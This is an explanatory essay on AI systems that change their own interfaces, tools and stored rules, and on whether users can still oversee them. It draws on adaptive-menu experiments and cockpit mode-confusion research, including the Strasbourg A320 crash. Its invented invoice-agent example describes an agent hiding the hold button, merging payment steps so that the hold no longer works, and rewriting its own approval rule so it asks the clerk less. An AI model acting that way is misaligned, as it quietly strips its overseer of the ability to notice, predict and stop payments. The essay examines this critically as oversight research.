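# AI systems that change their own interfaces, and whether users can still oversee them

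## What a user needs in order to oversee a changing system

An interface is the part of a system that a person uses to see what the system is doing and to act on it, such as the screen, buttons, menus, messages and manual. For most of the history of computing, people designed interfaces and changed them between product versions. Some AI systems now make such changes themselves while people are using them. They rearrange menus, create a new form for a single request, write new tools to work with, or revise the stored notes and rules that guide their later behaviour. Many of these changes save the user effort, but they can also leave the user with an outdated idea of what the system does. This matters most when the user is also responsible for catching the system's mistakes.

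Several of these systems are agents. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. For example, it might search a mailbox, fill in a form and then send a payment. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the model's requests and enforces permissions and budgets. The agent has its own interface, the tool interface, which consists of the operations it can request and the information it gets back, and which the user rarely sees.

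A user's mental model is what the user believes about how a system works and what it will do next. Norman (1986) explains in *Cognitive Engineering* that users cannot see the designer's conception of a system, so they form their own from the "system image", his name for everything the product presents, from knobs and displays to error messages. The resulting models are "neither complete nor accurate", but people act on them anyway. Norman's own refrigerator had one dial for the freezer and one for fresh food, so each dial appeared to control its own compartment. In fact the dials interacted, and because the temperature took a day to settle, trial and error was nearly useless. A system that alters itself adds another difficulty, because the user may have learned from the image of a version that no longer exists, and perhaps no designer has ever looked at the version now in use.

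In the study of machines with many functions, a mode is a state of a system that determines what a given input will do. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the example of a remote control for four devices. A viewer presses "VCR" and starts a film. The phone rings, and the mute button does nothing, because mute is a television function and the remote is still in VCR mode. Nothing on the remote shows which mode it is in. DePaul University's course notes, *Modes*, include a definition from the interface designer Jef Raskin, under which an interface is modal only if the user is not attending to its current state. By that standard, an indicator in a corner of the screen where nobody looks does little to help.

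### Four abilities

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight of AI as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary to reduce a risk. This definition is meant for high-risk uses, such as reading brain scans, where an organisation assigns the job to named people. For software in general, oversight can be defined more simply as a person's ability to notice what a system is doing, understand it, predict it, and stop or reverse it. When the system itself changes, users need to be able to notice the change, know the system's current state, predict its next action, and intervene or reverse what it has done.

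Noticing a change is a separate need because a user who has missed one has no reason to look anything up. Mode confusion is a user's false belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode does. Bredereke and Lankenau (2004), in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, use a toy machine to show how such a belief can persist unnoticed. The user's mental model diverges from the machine at the second input, but the machine's outputs keep matching the user's expectations until the fourth, so the user sees no sign of the error before then.

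Even an expert can lose track of a system's current state. Andre and Degani describe an incident in which Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow, rainy traffic, then later pressed the accelerator to drive at 60. After about ten miles, he had forgotten the setting. On the exit ramp he lifted his foot, expecting to coast. When the car slowed to just below 40, the cruise control cut in, and he lost control of the car as it sped into an intersection that happened to be empty. The switches looked the same whether the cruise control was merely on or was engaged and waiting, so a driver who had forgotten the setting could not have told which it was, even with a complete understanding of the mechanism.

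Andre and Degani argue that to predict a machine's next move, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, awareness of the events that trigger them, and a way to keep track of the present state. *Quenching Thirst for Human Machine Teaming Guidance*, from the US research organisation MITRE, treats predictability as part of observability. They are kept separate here because a screen can show the present state accurately without indicating what comes next. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) report in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* that pilots of highly automated aircraft have wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. Answering one of those questions does not answer the others.

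A user who knows what a system is doing but has no working control over it can only watch. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, pair observability with directability, the ability to redirect a machine fluently when something needs correcting. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer needs "epistemic access" (enough knowledge of the situation), "causal power" (the power to make a relevant difference), self-control and fitting intentions. They warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to influence the system, such as a stop button that does not work. The EU's AI Act legally requires several of these abilities for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor such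 a system, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

### What changes, and who changes it

Research on changing interfaces began with menus and toolbars, and its terms also apply to AI systems. *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (Findlater and McGrenere, 2004) sorts interfaces by whether they change during use and who controls the change. A static interface does not change. The system controls changes in an adaptive interface, and the user controls them in an adaptable, or customizable, one. In a mixed-initiative interface, the system and user share control, as when a spreadsheet program suggests a rearrangement and leaves the user to carry it out. These terms describe who controls a change, but not when it happens or whether anyone tells the user about it.

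The most familiar change is to the user's screen. The system, the user or a vendor's update may start it, between sessions or halfway through a task. Users can see the result, but they may not be told that anything changed. Findlater and McGrenere describe the menus of Microsoft Office 2000, which at first showed only some of the commands. The software added a command to this short menu when the user picked it from the full one, and removed a command that went unused for long enough. Users could switch the feature off or reset its data, but they could not view or edit the record of their habits that it relied on.

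An agent's tool interface can change while the screen stays the same. Developers usually write the tools, but an agent that can write code may also combine two operations or create a new one, sometimes during a task. Unless the harness reports the change, the user learns of it from a log or from its effects.

The agent's instructions and memory can also change. They include standing rules, notes from earlier jobs and a record of the user's preferences, and the developer, the user or the agent may write them. A line that the agent saves on Monday may affect nothing until a matching case turns up weeks later, and by then nobody connects the two. But this text is often in ordinary language, so anyone who gets to see it can read it, whereas most people can't read a change in program code.

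### An invented example: the invoice assistant

Suppose a small firm has an agent that pays its suppliers and a clerk who oversees it. Each invoice on the clerk's screen has a "hold payment" button. The agent prepares each payment with one tool in the morning and releases the money with another in the afternoon. A written rule requires it to ask the clerk before paying anything above €1,000. Over a month, the agent makes three changes. It moves the hold button into a side menu because the clerk rarely presses it. It merges the two payment tools into one because that is faster. And because the clerk has approved every request, it edits its rule so that it asks only about large invoices from new suppliers.

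Moving the button mainly hurts the clerk's ability to intervene. The clerk still knows which payments are pending and what the agent will do with them, but reaches for the button's old location when speed matters. The move is also hard to notice in advance, because people who rarely use a control tend to discover that it has moved only when they need it.

The merged tool does more harm, although the screen looks the same. Payments used to stay "prepared but not released" for several hours, during which the clerk could see them and act on them. Now they stay in that state for a fraction of a second. The hold button is still there, and pressing it may even bring up a confirmation, but the money has already gone, so the button has become what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The clerk is now wrong about the current state and about when money will leave the account, cannot stop it from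 leaving, and has no visible sign of when this began. The only way left to reverse a payment is to ask the supplier to send the money back.

Editing the rule undermines the clerk's ability to predict what the agent will do. The clerk still expects the agent to ask before paying an €8,000 invoice from a familiar supplier, but it no longer does. Under the old rule, if the agent asked nothing, there were no large invoices. Now the agent may have paid them without asking, but the clerk, who thinks the old rule is in force, still concludes that there were none. Suppose a fraudster has taken over a long-standing supplier's email account and sends an invoice with new bank details. Under the old rule, the agent's question would have given the clerk a reason to look at the invoice. After the change, the clerk still has all the same buttons but gets no prompt to use them.

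There is a sensible reason for each of these edits, and a reviewer who saw them one at a time might well approve all three. Together, though, they make the button harder to find, leave the clerk almost no time to use it, and give the clerk fewer reasons to think of it.

### Bainbridge's argument about monitoring

The clerk would have a further problem even if nothing on the screen ever moved. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on process plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, while removing the practice that kept them able to do so. Taking over requires manual skill, which deteriorates without use, and knowledge of the process, which people retain by using it. It also requires a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their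 shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who must step in suddenly has no such picture. Something has usually already gone wrong by the time the operator takes over, so the job then needs more skill than normal.

Watching is no easier. Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The problem is harder when a computer makes decisions faster than a person and considers more factors, because nobody can check each decision as it happens. The human monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. *The Ironies of Automation Still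 Going Strong at 30* later reviewed case studies from three fields and found that the ironies persisted, although technology had become faster and more reliable.

This carries over only partly to an office. Bainbridge's operators worked under time pressure, and Bainbridge acknowledges that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. A clerk who has a whole afternoon to query a payment is better placed than a pilot, at least until the agent merges the two payment steps. But the point about lost practice fits the clerk well. After a year in which the agent matched every invoice with its order, the clerk may no longer remember what a bad match looks like. The agent took the clerk's unbroken run of approvals as a reason to ask less, but the clerk could have approved everything because the agent was reliable or because the clerk had stopped reading the requests.

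Bainbridge also considered a proposal to have a computer work out which kind of skill an operator was using and switch the display to match. Bainbridge replied that no one knew how confused operators would be by display changes they did not control, and advised keeping at least one permanent source for each type of information that operators could not easily derive from the other types.

### When a change makes checking easier

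A system does not have to stay the same for people to oversee it. Norman's refrigerator and the layout of Degani's cruise control never changed, yet both confused people. Bredereke and Lankenau quote the computer scientist John Rushby's view that most automation surprises come from designs so poor that "no plausible mental model can represent" them accurately. If he is right, replacing such a design helps oversight, whether a person or the system itself replaces it. Findlater and McGrenere report a similar argument for adaptive interfaces, that with the right algorithm users could focus on their tasks instead of managing their tools.

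The invoice assistant could have made helpful changes of the same three kinds. It could have brought the hold button forward, next to the amount, whenever a supplier's bank details differed from last month's. It could have merged the check of those details with the preparation of the payment, so that no payment reached the clerk unchecked. It could have edited its rule so that it asked more often after a mistake. Norman describes a useful merger in plumbing. A single-lever tap lets people set flow and temperature directly, which two taps do not, although it hides the mechanism and so takes newcomers slightly longer to understand.

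Much depends on how the system makes the change. Findlater and Gajos (2009), in *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, distinguish moving a menu item from copying it. If the system copies an item to the top of the menu as a shortcut, the original stays where the user learned to find it, so the user can ignore the adaptation. They also distinguish how often an interface changes from its predictability, meaning how well a user can anticipate what it will change or do. A list of the most recently used commands may change with every click and still be predictable because the user can understand its rule. Similarly, a hold button that moves often under a rule the clerk knows might do less harm than one that moves once without explanation.

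Klein and colleagues are less hopeful about adaptation in general. They argue that making agents more adaptable may make them less predictable, and that people may hesitate to adjust their own habits to a system that keeps adjusting to them. They propose letting people set explicit policies that limit what an agent may do, so that its behaviour is predictable at least within those limits. For the clerk, such a policy might allow the agent to rearrange the screen but not to change the rule about when to ask. Changes within the limits would still have to be inspectable, meaning that the user can see them, read them, compare them with the previous state and undo them. Inspection also takes time. Klein and colleagues note that working together requires effort for signalling and monitoring, and a clerk who gets forty notices a day about small changes will soon stop opening them.

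## What experiments on self-rearranging menus found

Since the 1980s, researchers have tested interfaces that change themselves, mostly menus and toolbars. These are easy to study because the experimenter can control exactly how they change and time how long participants take to find a command. Most experiments measured speed and satisfaction, but a menu can do well on both while leaving its user worse at overseeing the software. A few also tested whether users could predict the changes, and one series tested whether users lost track of what the program could do.

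### How adaptive menus work

An adaptive menu records which commands a person uses, predicts which ones they will want next, and makes those easier to reach. Microsoft Office 2000 did this with short menus that hid the other commands. To see the full menu, the user had to hover over the short one for a few seconds or click an arrow at the bottom.

A split menu shows a few likely commands at the top and all the others below, in their usual order. Sears and Shneiderman (1994), in *Split Menus*, reported that the design cut selection times by 17 to 58% in two studies under normal working conditions. As Findlater and Gajos point out, though, the layout changed only once during the study. In a fully adaptive split menu, the software keeps revising the top part while the user works. When it moves a command up, the neighbouring commands close the gap, so someone who has learned to click the third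 item from the bottom may hit the wrong one.

### Early results that disagreed

Greenberg and Witten (1985), in *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*, tested a computerised telephone directory with more than a thousand entries, which people searched by working down through a series of menus. The adaptive version shortened the path to the names a person looked up most. Witten, Greenberg and Cleary (1983), in *Personalizable Directories*, had already described how modelling the user in this way could reduce the average number of selections. In the 1985 experiment, people found names faster with the adaptive menus than with fixed ones. Greenberg and Witten concluded that this refuted published objections to adaptive interfaces, but accepted that it might not hold for other kinds of interface.

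*A Self-Regulating Adaptive System* (Trevellyan and Browne, 1987) describes a design in which the software assesses whether its own adaptations are succeeding. Findlater and Gajos cite this work for the point that some adaptive mechanisms help novices but not experts. If so, a gain seen in a one-hour experiment may fade as people learn where things are. In 1989, Mitchell and Shneiderman tested a menu that kept reordering its items by frequency of use. People were slower with it, reported feeling disoriented and strongly preferred a fixed alphabetical list.

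Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues (2006), in *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces*, suggest that the telephone directory succeeded because it was too large for anyone to build up a strong motor memory of where each name was, so rearranging it disrupted little. Rearranging a fifteen-item menu would be much more disruptive for an office worker who opens it many times a day.

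### Static, adaptable and adaptive menus compared

In 2004, Findlater and McGrenere ran what they said was the first comparison of speed between menus that the system changes and menus that the user changes. Each of their 27 undergraduate participants used three kinds of split menu, all with room for four commands at the top. In the static menu, the experimenters filled those places with the commands the task required most often. In the adaptable menu, the places started empty, and participants filled them by clicking small arrows. In the adaptive menu, the software kept two places for frequent commands and two for recent ones. Whenever a participant picked a command from the lower part, the software moved it to the top part and moved another command down.

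Participants made a sequence of 200 selections taken from the logs of an administrative assistant's work in Microsoft Word. The experimenters disguised the names, so that "New" in the File menu might become "Paris" in a menu of cities. Participants went through the same sequence twice with each menu, and only the second run counted. In that run they took an average of 307 seconds with the static menu, 319 with the adaptable one and 332 with the adaptive one. The adaptive menu was significantly slower than the static one, by about an eighth of a second per selection, regardless of which menu participants used first.

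The adaptable menu did worse when participants used it first, mainly because four of the five people who didn't customise it were in that group. Those four had not yet seen a menu with the useful commands at the top, and apparently didn't see the point of customising. The 22 who did customise averaged 301 seconds with the adaptable menu, against 302 with the static one. Fifteen participants liked the adaptable menu best, eight the adaptive and four the static. Fifteen called the adaptive menu the most frustrating, and only one chose the adaptable menu.

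The test was hard for the adaptive menu because it was the only one that had to predict which items participants would need. The experimenters had arranged the static menu with full knowledge of the task, which Findlater and McGrenere admit would be difficult in practice, and participants customised the adaptable menu after rehearsing the exact sequence they were about to repeat. Some of those who liked the adaptive menu said it was fast before they knew where items were, which fits the idea that adaptation helps beginners most.

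An earlier field study by McGrenere and colleagues also supported user control. Most participants preferred a version of Word they had customised themselves to the one with Office's adaptive menus. But Gajos and colleagues point out that the customised version was far sparser, so its simplicity may explain the preference.

### Copying a command instead of moving it

Gajos and colleagues built three adaptive versions of Word to try to separate the benefit of a shortcut from the harm of a shifting layout. The first copied predicted commands to an extra toolbar and changed nothing else. The second moved commands out of pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which pushed the neighbouring buttons aside. The third highlighted predicted commands in magenta.

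Twenty-six volunteers completed flowcharts, sorted quotations and edited posters with each version and with an unchanging one. They rated the copying toolbar significantly above the unchanging interface, but not the moving version, although in theory it saved the most menu openings. They found the magenta highlights distracting. Task times varied too much to show which design was faster, so eight participants did a simpler test, clicking specified buttons as fast as they could. They were significantly faster with copying than with no adaptation, and marginally faster with moving. Copying and moving did not differ significantly in speed, though a test with so few people could easily have missed a modest difference. Findlater and Gajos later described copying as faster than the original moving design, but these results don't establish that.

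Copying leaves the user free to ignore the adaptation but adds a second place to look. In the button-clicking test, participants passed over a helpful copy between 7 and 19% of the time. Some preferred the moving version because the promoted button appeared close to where they were already looking.

Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues avoided both problems with a technique they call ephemeral adaptation. When the menu opens, the predicted items appear immediately and the others fade in gradually, all in their usual positions. In two experiments with 48 users in total, these menus were faster than static ones when the predictions were accurate, and not significantly slower when they were poor.

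### Accuracy against predictability

All these designs depend on good guesses about what the user wants. To measure how much accuracy matters, Tsandilas and schraefel (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of Adaptation Techniques*, simulated the guesses and set their accuracy. Twelve volunteers searched for country names in randomly ordered lists of 50. The system highlighted four or eight names, and the right one was among them in 60, 80 or 100% of searches. Five searches took an average of 11.7 seconds when the right name was always highlighted, 21.3 at 80% and 29.1 at 60%.

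Some of that slowdown came from searches in which the suggestion was correct. Finding a correctly highlighted name took 2.31 seconds when the system was always right and 2.70 seconds when it was right 60% of the time, which Tsandilas and schraefel attributed to falling trust. Nine of the twelve participants believed the 60% system had been wrong more than half the time. Wrong suggestions did more harm in a version that also shrank the names it did not suggest. That version was slightly faster than highlighting alone when the suggestions were perfect, but the advantage disappeared as accuracy fell. At the two lower accuracy levels, people made 105 selection errors with it, compared with 42 with highlighting alone.

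Designers often have to choose between a simple rule that users can follow and a more accurate statistical model that they can't. Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) studied this trade-off in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*. Their 23 participants used a version of Word with an extra toolbar of eight copied buttons. In the predictable conditions, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable conditions, its contents changed at random, to represent the worst case of an algorithm that users can't understand. In both cases, the researchers made sure the toolbar contained the required button either 50% or 70% of the time.

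| Average result | Random, 50% accurate | Random, 70% accurate | Predictable, 50% accurate | Predictable, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task set (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Helpful copies that participants used | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "I knew when the extra toolbar would have what I needed" (out of 7) | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |
| Feeling in control (out of 7) | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
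| Frustration (out of 7) | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |

The researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use. Instead, higher accuracy made people faster and more willing to use the toolbar, while predictability had no significant effect on either. Participants worked faster with the random toolbar at 70% accuracy than with the predictable one at 50%, and found it more useful and less frustrating. The researchers had made the difference in predictability as large as they could. The predictable toolbar followed a rule that most participants could describe afterwards, and the random one followed no rule. A gain of 20 percentage points in accuracy still outweighed that difference, which counts against always putting predictability first.

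But when this toolbar showed an unexpected button, the user lost only a glance, since the original was still in its usual place. The tasks involved no money, and participants could see on the screen exactly which button to find. Predictability did improve the two ratings closest to oversight, feeling in control and knowing when the toolbar would help. Eye-tracking of a small sample of participants also favored the predictable toolbar. They looked at the toolbar without finding the button 34% of the time when it was predictable and 41% when it was random. Gajos and colleagues concluded that improving either predictability or accuracy cannot fully make up for a loss in the other.

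Many participants described the random toolbar's behaviour as random, but they often assumed that it had a purpose and that the algorithm was trying to "guess" or "help". People could thus make heavy use of a toolbar that the experimenters had set to be right 70% of the time, yet have a false mental model of how it worked.

### The break-even accuracy

A short calculation shows how good the guesses must be. Suppose that a correct adaptation saves the user *s* seconds, that a wrong one costs *c* seconds, and that the system is right in a fraction *a* of cases. The average gain per selection is

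*a* × *s* − (1 − *a*) × *c*

which is positive when *a* is greater than *c*/(*s* + *c*). If a correct guess saves one second and a wrong one costs half a second, adaptation pays above an accuracy of one third. If a wrong guess costs two seconds, because the command has moved and the user has to hunt for it, the threshold rises to two thirds. Copying a command keeps *c* small, so even a mediocre algorithm can be worth having.

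When highlighting was 60% accurate in the country-name experiment, people took about 2.7 seconds to find a correctly highlighted name and, with plain highlighting, about 8.7 seconds to find one the system had missed. Tsandilas and schraefel did not time an ordinary list, but they argued that searching one would be no faster than searching for a missed name. If so, *c* is zero and highlighting saves time on average at any accuracy above zero. But people may lose time by checking the highlighted names first. If an ordinary list took 8 seconds, a correct suggestion would save 5.3 seconds and a wrong one would waste 0.7, so the break-even accuracy would be about 12%. It would reach 60% only if an ordinary list took about 5.1 seconds.

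The experiments suggest that *s* and *c* vary, although the formula treats them as fixed. People respond more slowly to correct suggestions from a system that often errs, and they pass over more of its helpful copies. The saving therefore shrinks as accuracy falls, so an inaccurate system performs worse than the formula predicts.

The formula also leaves out whether people know about functions they do not use. Suppose the invoice clerk makes 1,000 menu selections a month with an adaptive menu that is 80% accurate, saves one second when right and loses half a second when wrong. The clerk gains an average of 0.7 seconds per selection, or nearly twelve minutes a month. But the menu has also hidden a command that compares a supplier's bank details with last month's, because the clerk has never used it. When the fraudulent €8,000 invoice arrives, the clerk does not think of the command and lets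 the payment through. The formula does not include this loss because it counts only the time spent on selections the clerk makes.

### Functions that users never learn about

In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) distinguish two measures. Findability is how quickly users locate a function they know exists, and awareness is how far they notice and can recall functions they have not used. Of all the measures in this research, awareness comes closest to oversight, because people can't use a control to check or stop a system if they don't know it is there.

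Thirty people who had never created a PowerPoint presentation took part in three groups. One group began with the full interface of 260 commands. Another began with a minimal version that showed only 44 basic commands. The third began with a version that kept most of the advanced commands visible but blocked them and marked their icons with a small "x". Everyone completed a simple task, then moved to the full interface for a harder one. Participants then marked which commands they definitely remembered on a list that mixed 20 advanced commands neither task had required with five that do not exist in PowerPoint.

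After a correction for guessing, people who had started with the full interface recognised 7.1 of the 20 on average. The minimal group recognised 3.1, even though they too had every command on the screen during the longer second task, which took 26 minutes on average across the groups. The group with marked commands recognised 6.2, not significantly different from either of the others. People in the minimal group also claimed to remember 24% of the invented commands, against 10% in the full-interface group, but the researchers did not test that difference separately.

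The minimal interface did better by the usual standards. Its users found basic commands faster in the simple task and were no slower with them in the harder one, and nine of the ten would have chosen to keep using it. Only the recognition test showed a disadvantage.

The evidence is weak in two ways. Findlater and McGrenere expected participants with lower awareness to take longer over 18 advanced commands in the harder task, but found no difference in time between the groups. They suspect the effect was too small to detect given the general difficulty of that task. The experimenters also chose which commands to hide, so the study tested a reduced interface rather than one that adapts itself.

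Their later experiments did use adaptive menus. Findlater and Gajos report that split menus with more accurate predictions made people more efficient but less aware of the commands they had not used, while less accurate menus had the opposite effect. The menus hid no commands, but they focused people's attention on the few at the top, which was apparently enough to lower awareness of the rest. Cisternas, in *Personalization*, a set of course slides on this research, gives the accuracy levels as 50% and 78% and adds that a smaller screen also lowered awareness.

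A follow-up with 30 participants tested again for an effect on performance. People practised with the menus and then selected items they had not used in practice. This time, according to Findlater and Gajos, highly accurate adaptation did make them worse at the new tasks. Under the break-even formula, a more accurate menu is always better, but the formula leaves out a drawback that increased with accuracy in these experiments.

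Giving users control does not automatically remove this trade-off. Findlater (2009) explains in *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces* that it first emerged in interviews with long-term users of software they customised themselves. People who hide features they don't need can also forget which ones they hid, although they at least know that they hid some.

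### The debate over direct manipulation and agents

Many of these experiments reflect a disagreement that Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two conferences in 1997. Shneiderman, a co-inventor of the split menu, defended direct manipulation, in which people act on visible objects, such as by dragging a file into a folder, see the result at once and can easily reverse it. He wanted interfaces to be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, so that users would feel responsible for what they did. Maes argued for software agents that learn a person's habits and take over some of the work. She thought ordinary people would have to delegate because computers were giving them more information and more tasks than they could manage by hand. She saw agents as an addition to direct manipulation and agreed that users had to stay in control of them.

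The menu experiments partly support both sides. People in the 2004 study liked the menu they controlled and did well with it once they understood why they should customise it. The 2008 result favours Maes, since an accurate system helped people even when they could not follow its reasoning. But neither experiment tested anything close to the delegation she had in mind, in which an agent acts while the user does something else.

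In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research proposed a way to combine the two approaches. His example was LookOut, a program that read an email, inferred whether the user wanted to arrange a meeting, and could fill in a calendar entry. Horvitz advised designers to treat the user's goal as uncertain and to weigh the expected benefit of acting against the expected harm of acting wrongly. The system should also consider whether the user is busy, ask a question when the answer would settle an important doubt, and let the user start or stop the service directly. When unsure, it should do less. For instance, if LookOut could not work out the time of a meeting, it could open the calendar at the right week and leave the rest to the user.

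The calculation is a fuller version of the break-even formula. Horvitz assigned values to acting and not acting, both when the user has the goal and when the user does not, and derived how probable the goal must be for acting to be better. A third option, asking the user, is best in a middle range of probabilities. A designer can therefore set a very high threshold for a change that could cause serious harm, such as moving a hold button. But the designer has to include that harm in the calculation, and lost awareness is easy to omit because it appears slowly.

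*Supporting Interface Customization Using a Mixed-Initiative Approach* (Bunt, Conati and McGrenere, 2007) describes a system that estimates which customisations would save a particular user the most time and suggests them unobtrusively. In the paper's evaluation, users preferred this to customising without help. Findlater and Gajos suggest that an adaptive system could also predict which unfamiliar functions might be useful to someone. An invoice assistant built that way could point out the hold button because the clerk hasn't been using it.

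## Cockpit automation that changed mode unnoticed

The menus in those experiments moved commands without changing what they did. In an airliner, a knob's effect can depend on the autopilot's mode, which can change without a command from either pilot. Aviation researchers have studied the resulting confusion for decades, and accident investigators have reconstructed flights in which the crew was probably wrong about what the autopilot was doing.

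### How an aircraft changes mode

An autopilot steers towards targets that the pilots set, such as an altitude, a heading or a rate of climb. Its mode determines which target it follows and how. On the MD-88 airliner, the autopilot in vertical speed mode climbs at a set rate, such as 2,000 feet per minute. In airspeed mode, it climbs at whatever rate keeps the speed constant. An active mode is controlling the aircraft, while an armed mode will take over when a condition is met, such as reaching a chosen altitude. On many airliners, pilots can also program a route into a flight management system, a computer that can then fly the aircraft through a long series of modes.

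Cockpit automation can change mode because the pilot selects a new mode, because the aircraft reaches a target, or because the software intervenes to prevent something unsafe, as Sarter and Woods (1993) explain in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. If a Boeing 737-300 pilot asks for too steep a climb in vertical speed mode, the system switches to another mode to keep a safe airspeed. A pilot who doesn't notice the change will still expect the steep climb.

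A pilot can also change the mode by accident while doing something else. Sarter and Woods describe the 1990 crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore, in which the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude selected earlier, this also activated "open descent", a mode that sets the engines to idle and ignores any altitude limits in the programmed route. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to the earlier altitude, and so had no reason to check the mode display. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

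The instrument panel shows the current mode, usually as a short label. On some aircraft, a green box appears briefly around the label when it changes. Pilots still miss 30 to 40% of these highlighted changes, according to Boeing research reported by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008).

*Automation Surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997) uses the term "automation surprise" for cases where the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. Before the surprise, a misunderstanding has already led the crew to expect something other than what the system is set up to do.

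It is hard to say how often mode changes go unnoticed. An analysis quoted by MITRE found a lack of mode awareness in only 6% of incident and accident reports, but noted that people have difficulty reporting something they were not aware of. Newer training has not eliminated the problem, and Dekker (2019) still called automation surprises a significant safety concern in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*. In February 2019, a Boeing 767 cargo aircraft crashed near Houston after go-around mode, which adds power and raises the nose to abandon a landing, was activated inadvertently. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the first officer's response to the activation as the most likely cause, according to AVweb's *NTSB Cites Pilot Performance In Atlas Air Crash*.

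### Testing what pilots knew

Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which took about an hour. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers designed the flight around difficulties they had found in a survey of pilots and in training sessions. During quiet periods, they asked questions that required pilots to apply their knowledge to the flight in progress.

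Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most of the pilots did badly when they had to anticipate what the automation would do or deal with something unusual.

| What the pilot had to do | Pilots who did it, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Include disconnecting the automatic throttle when explaining how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Name both main mode labels that appear during the take-off run | 5 |
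| Recall the height at which go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 |

During take-off, the automatic throttle pushes the engines to take-off power, and until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, a pilot cannot permanently override it by moving the levers. In the first task, sixteen pilots said they would pull the levers back, reverse the engines and brake. The automatic throttle would push the levers forward again if the pilots then let go. Three of the sixteen realised they had not accounted for this when the researchers asked about it directly.

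Later in the flight, the researchers switched off the signal from the glideslope, a radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The pointer and guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to tell someone about a fault.

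Experience helped with some problems. Five of the six trainees entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would follow it, making this mistake nine times in all. Only two of the fourteen experienced pilots did so, once each. But several experienced pilots also had gaps in their knowledge, and one participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." The pilots had never discovered these gaps because they used a few familiar methods and rarely met situations that would have exposed them.

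These numbers do not measure how often pilots make mistakes in normal flying, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult situations and the participants flew without a regular crew partner. Several of the failures, including the one about aborting the take-off, were wrong answers to questions. In a real aborted take-off, a pilot who felt the levers move forward might well have stopped them. Still, the pilots flew competently for most of the hour, so watching them on a routine flight would have revealed little about what they misunderstood.

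### The Strasbourg accident

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The captain had planned to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet per minute.

The pilots set the descent on the flight control unit, a panel below the windscreen, where two modes shared a knob and a small display window. They chose a slope in degrees in flight path angle mode, or a rate of descent in vertical speed mode, which the window showed in hundreds of feet per minute. According to *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, a slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". A nearby label showed the mode. Sarter and Woods drew attention to a display of this kind in August 1993, three months before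 the French investigators finished their report.

The two settings lead to very different descents. The rate of descent on a given slope is

rate of descent = ground speed × tan(angle)

At a ground speed of 140 knots, a 3.3-degree slope requires a descent of roughly 820 feet per minute. *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg*, a synopsis published by the RVS research group, gives a similar normal rate of 800 feet per minute. The Air Inter aircraft was descending about four times as fast.

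The crew could easily have left the autopilot in the wrong mode. One button switched it between two pairs of settings: vertical speed with heading, and flight path angle with track over the ground. The captain was using heading mode to follow the air traffic controller's turn instructions. The airline's procedure required pilots to switch to flight path angle and track earlier in the approach. If the captain forgot to press the button, or did not press it properly, and then selected "33" for a slope of 3.3 degrees, the autopilot would have started a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

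Several things, including the altimeter, could have revealed the error in the last 45 seconds or so before impact. But the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes both pilots as preoccupied with lining up the aircraft with the runway. The co-pilot was extending the flaps when the descent began. Company rules required him to call out mode changes, but he missed all six occasions to do so. The rules did not require either pilot to call out the selected angle or rate. The captain had 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. Air Inter had also chosen not to install a ground proximity warning system, which the Commission estimated would have sounded 18 seconds before impact.

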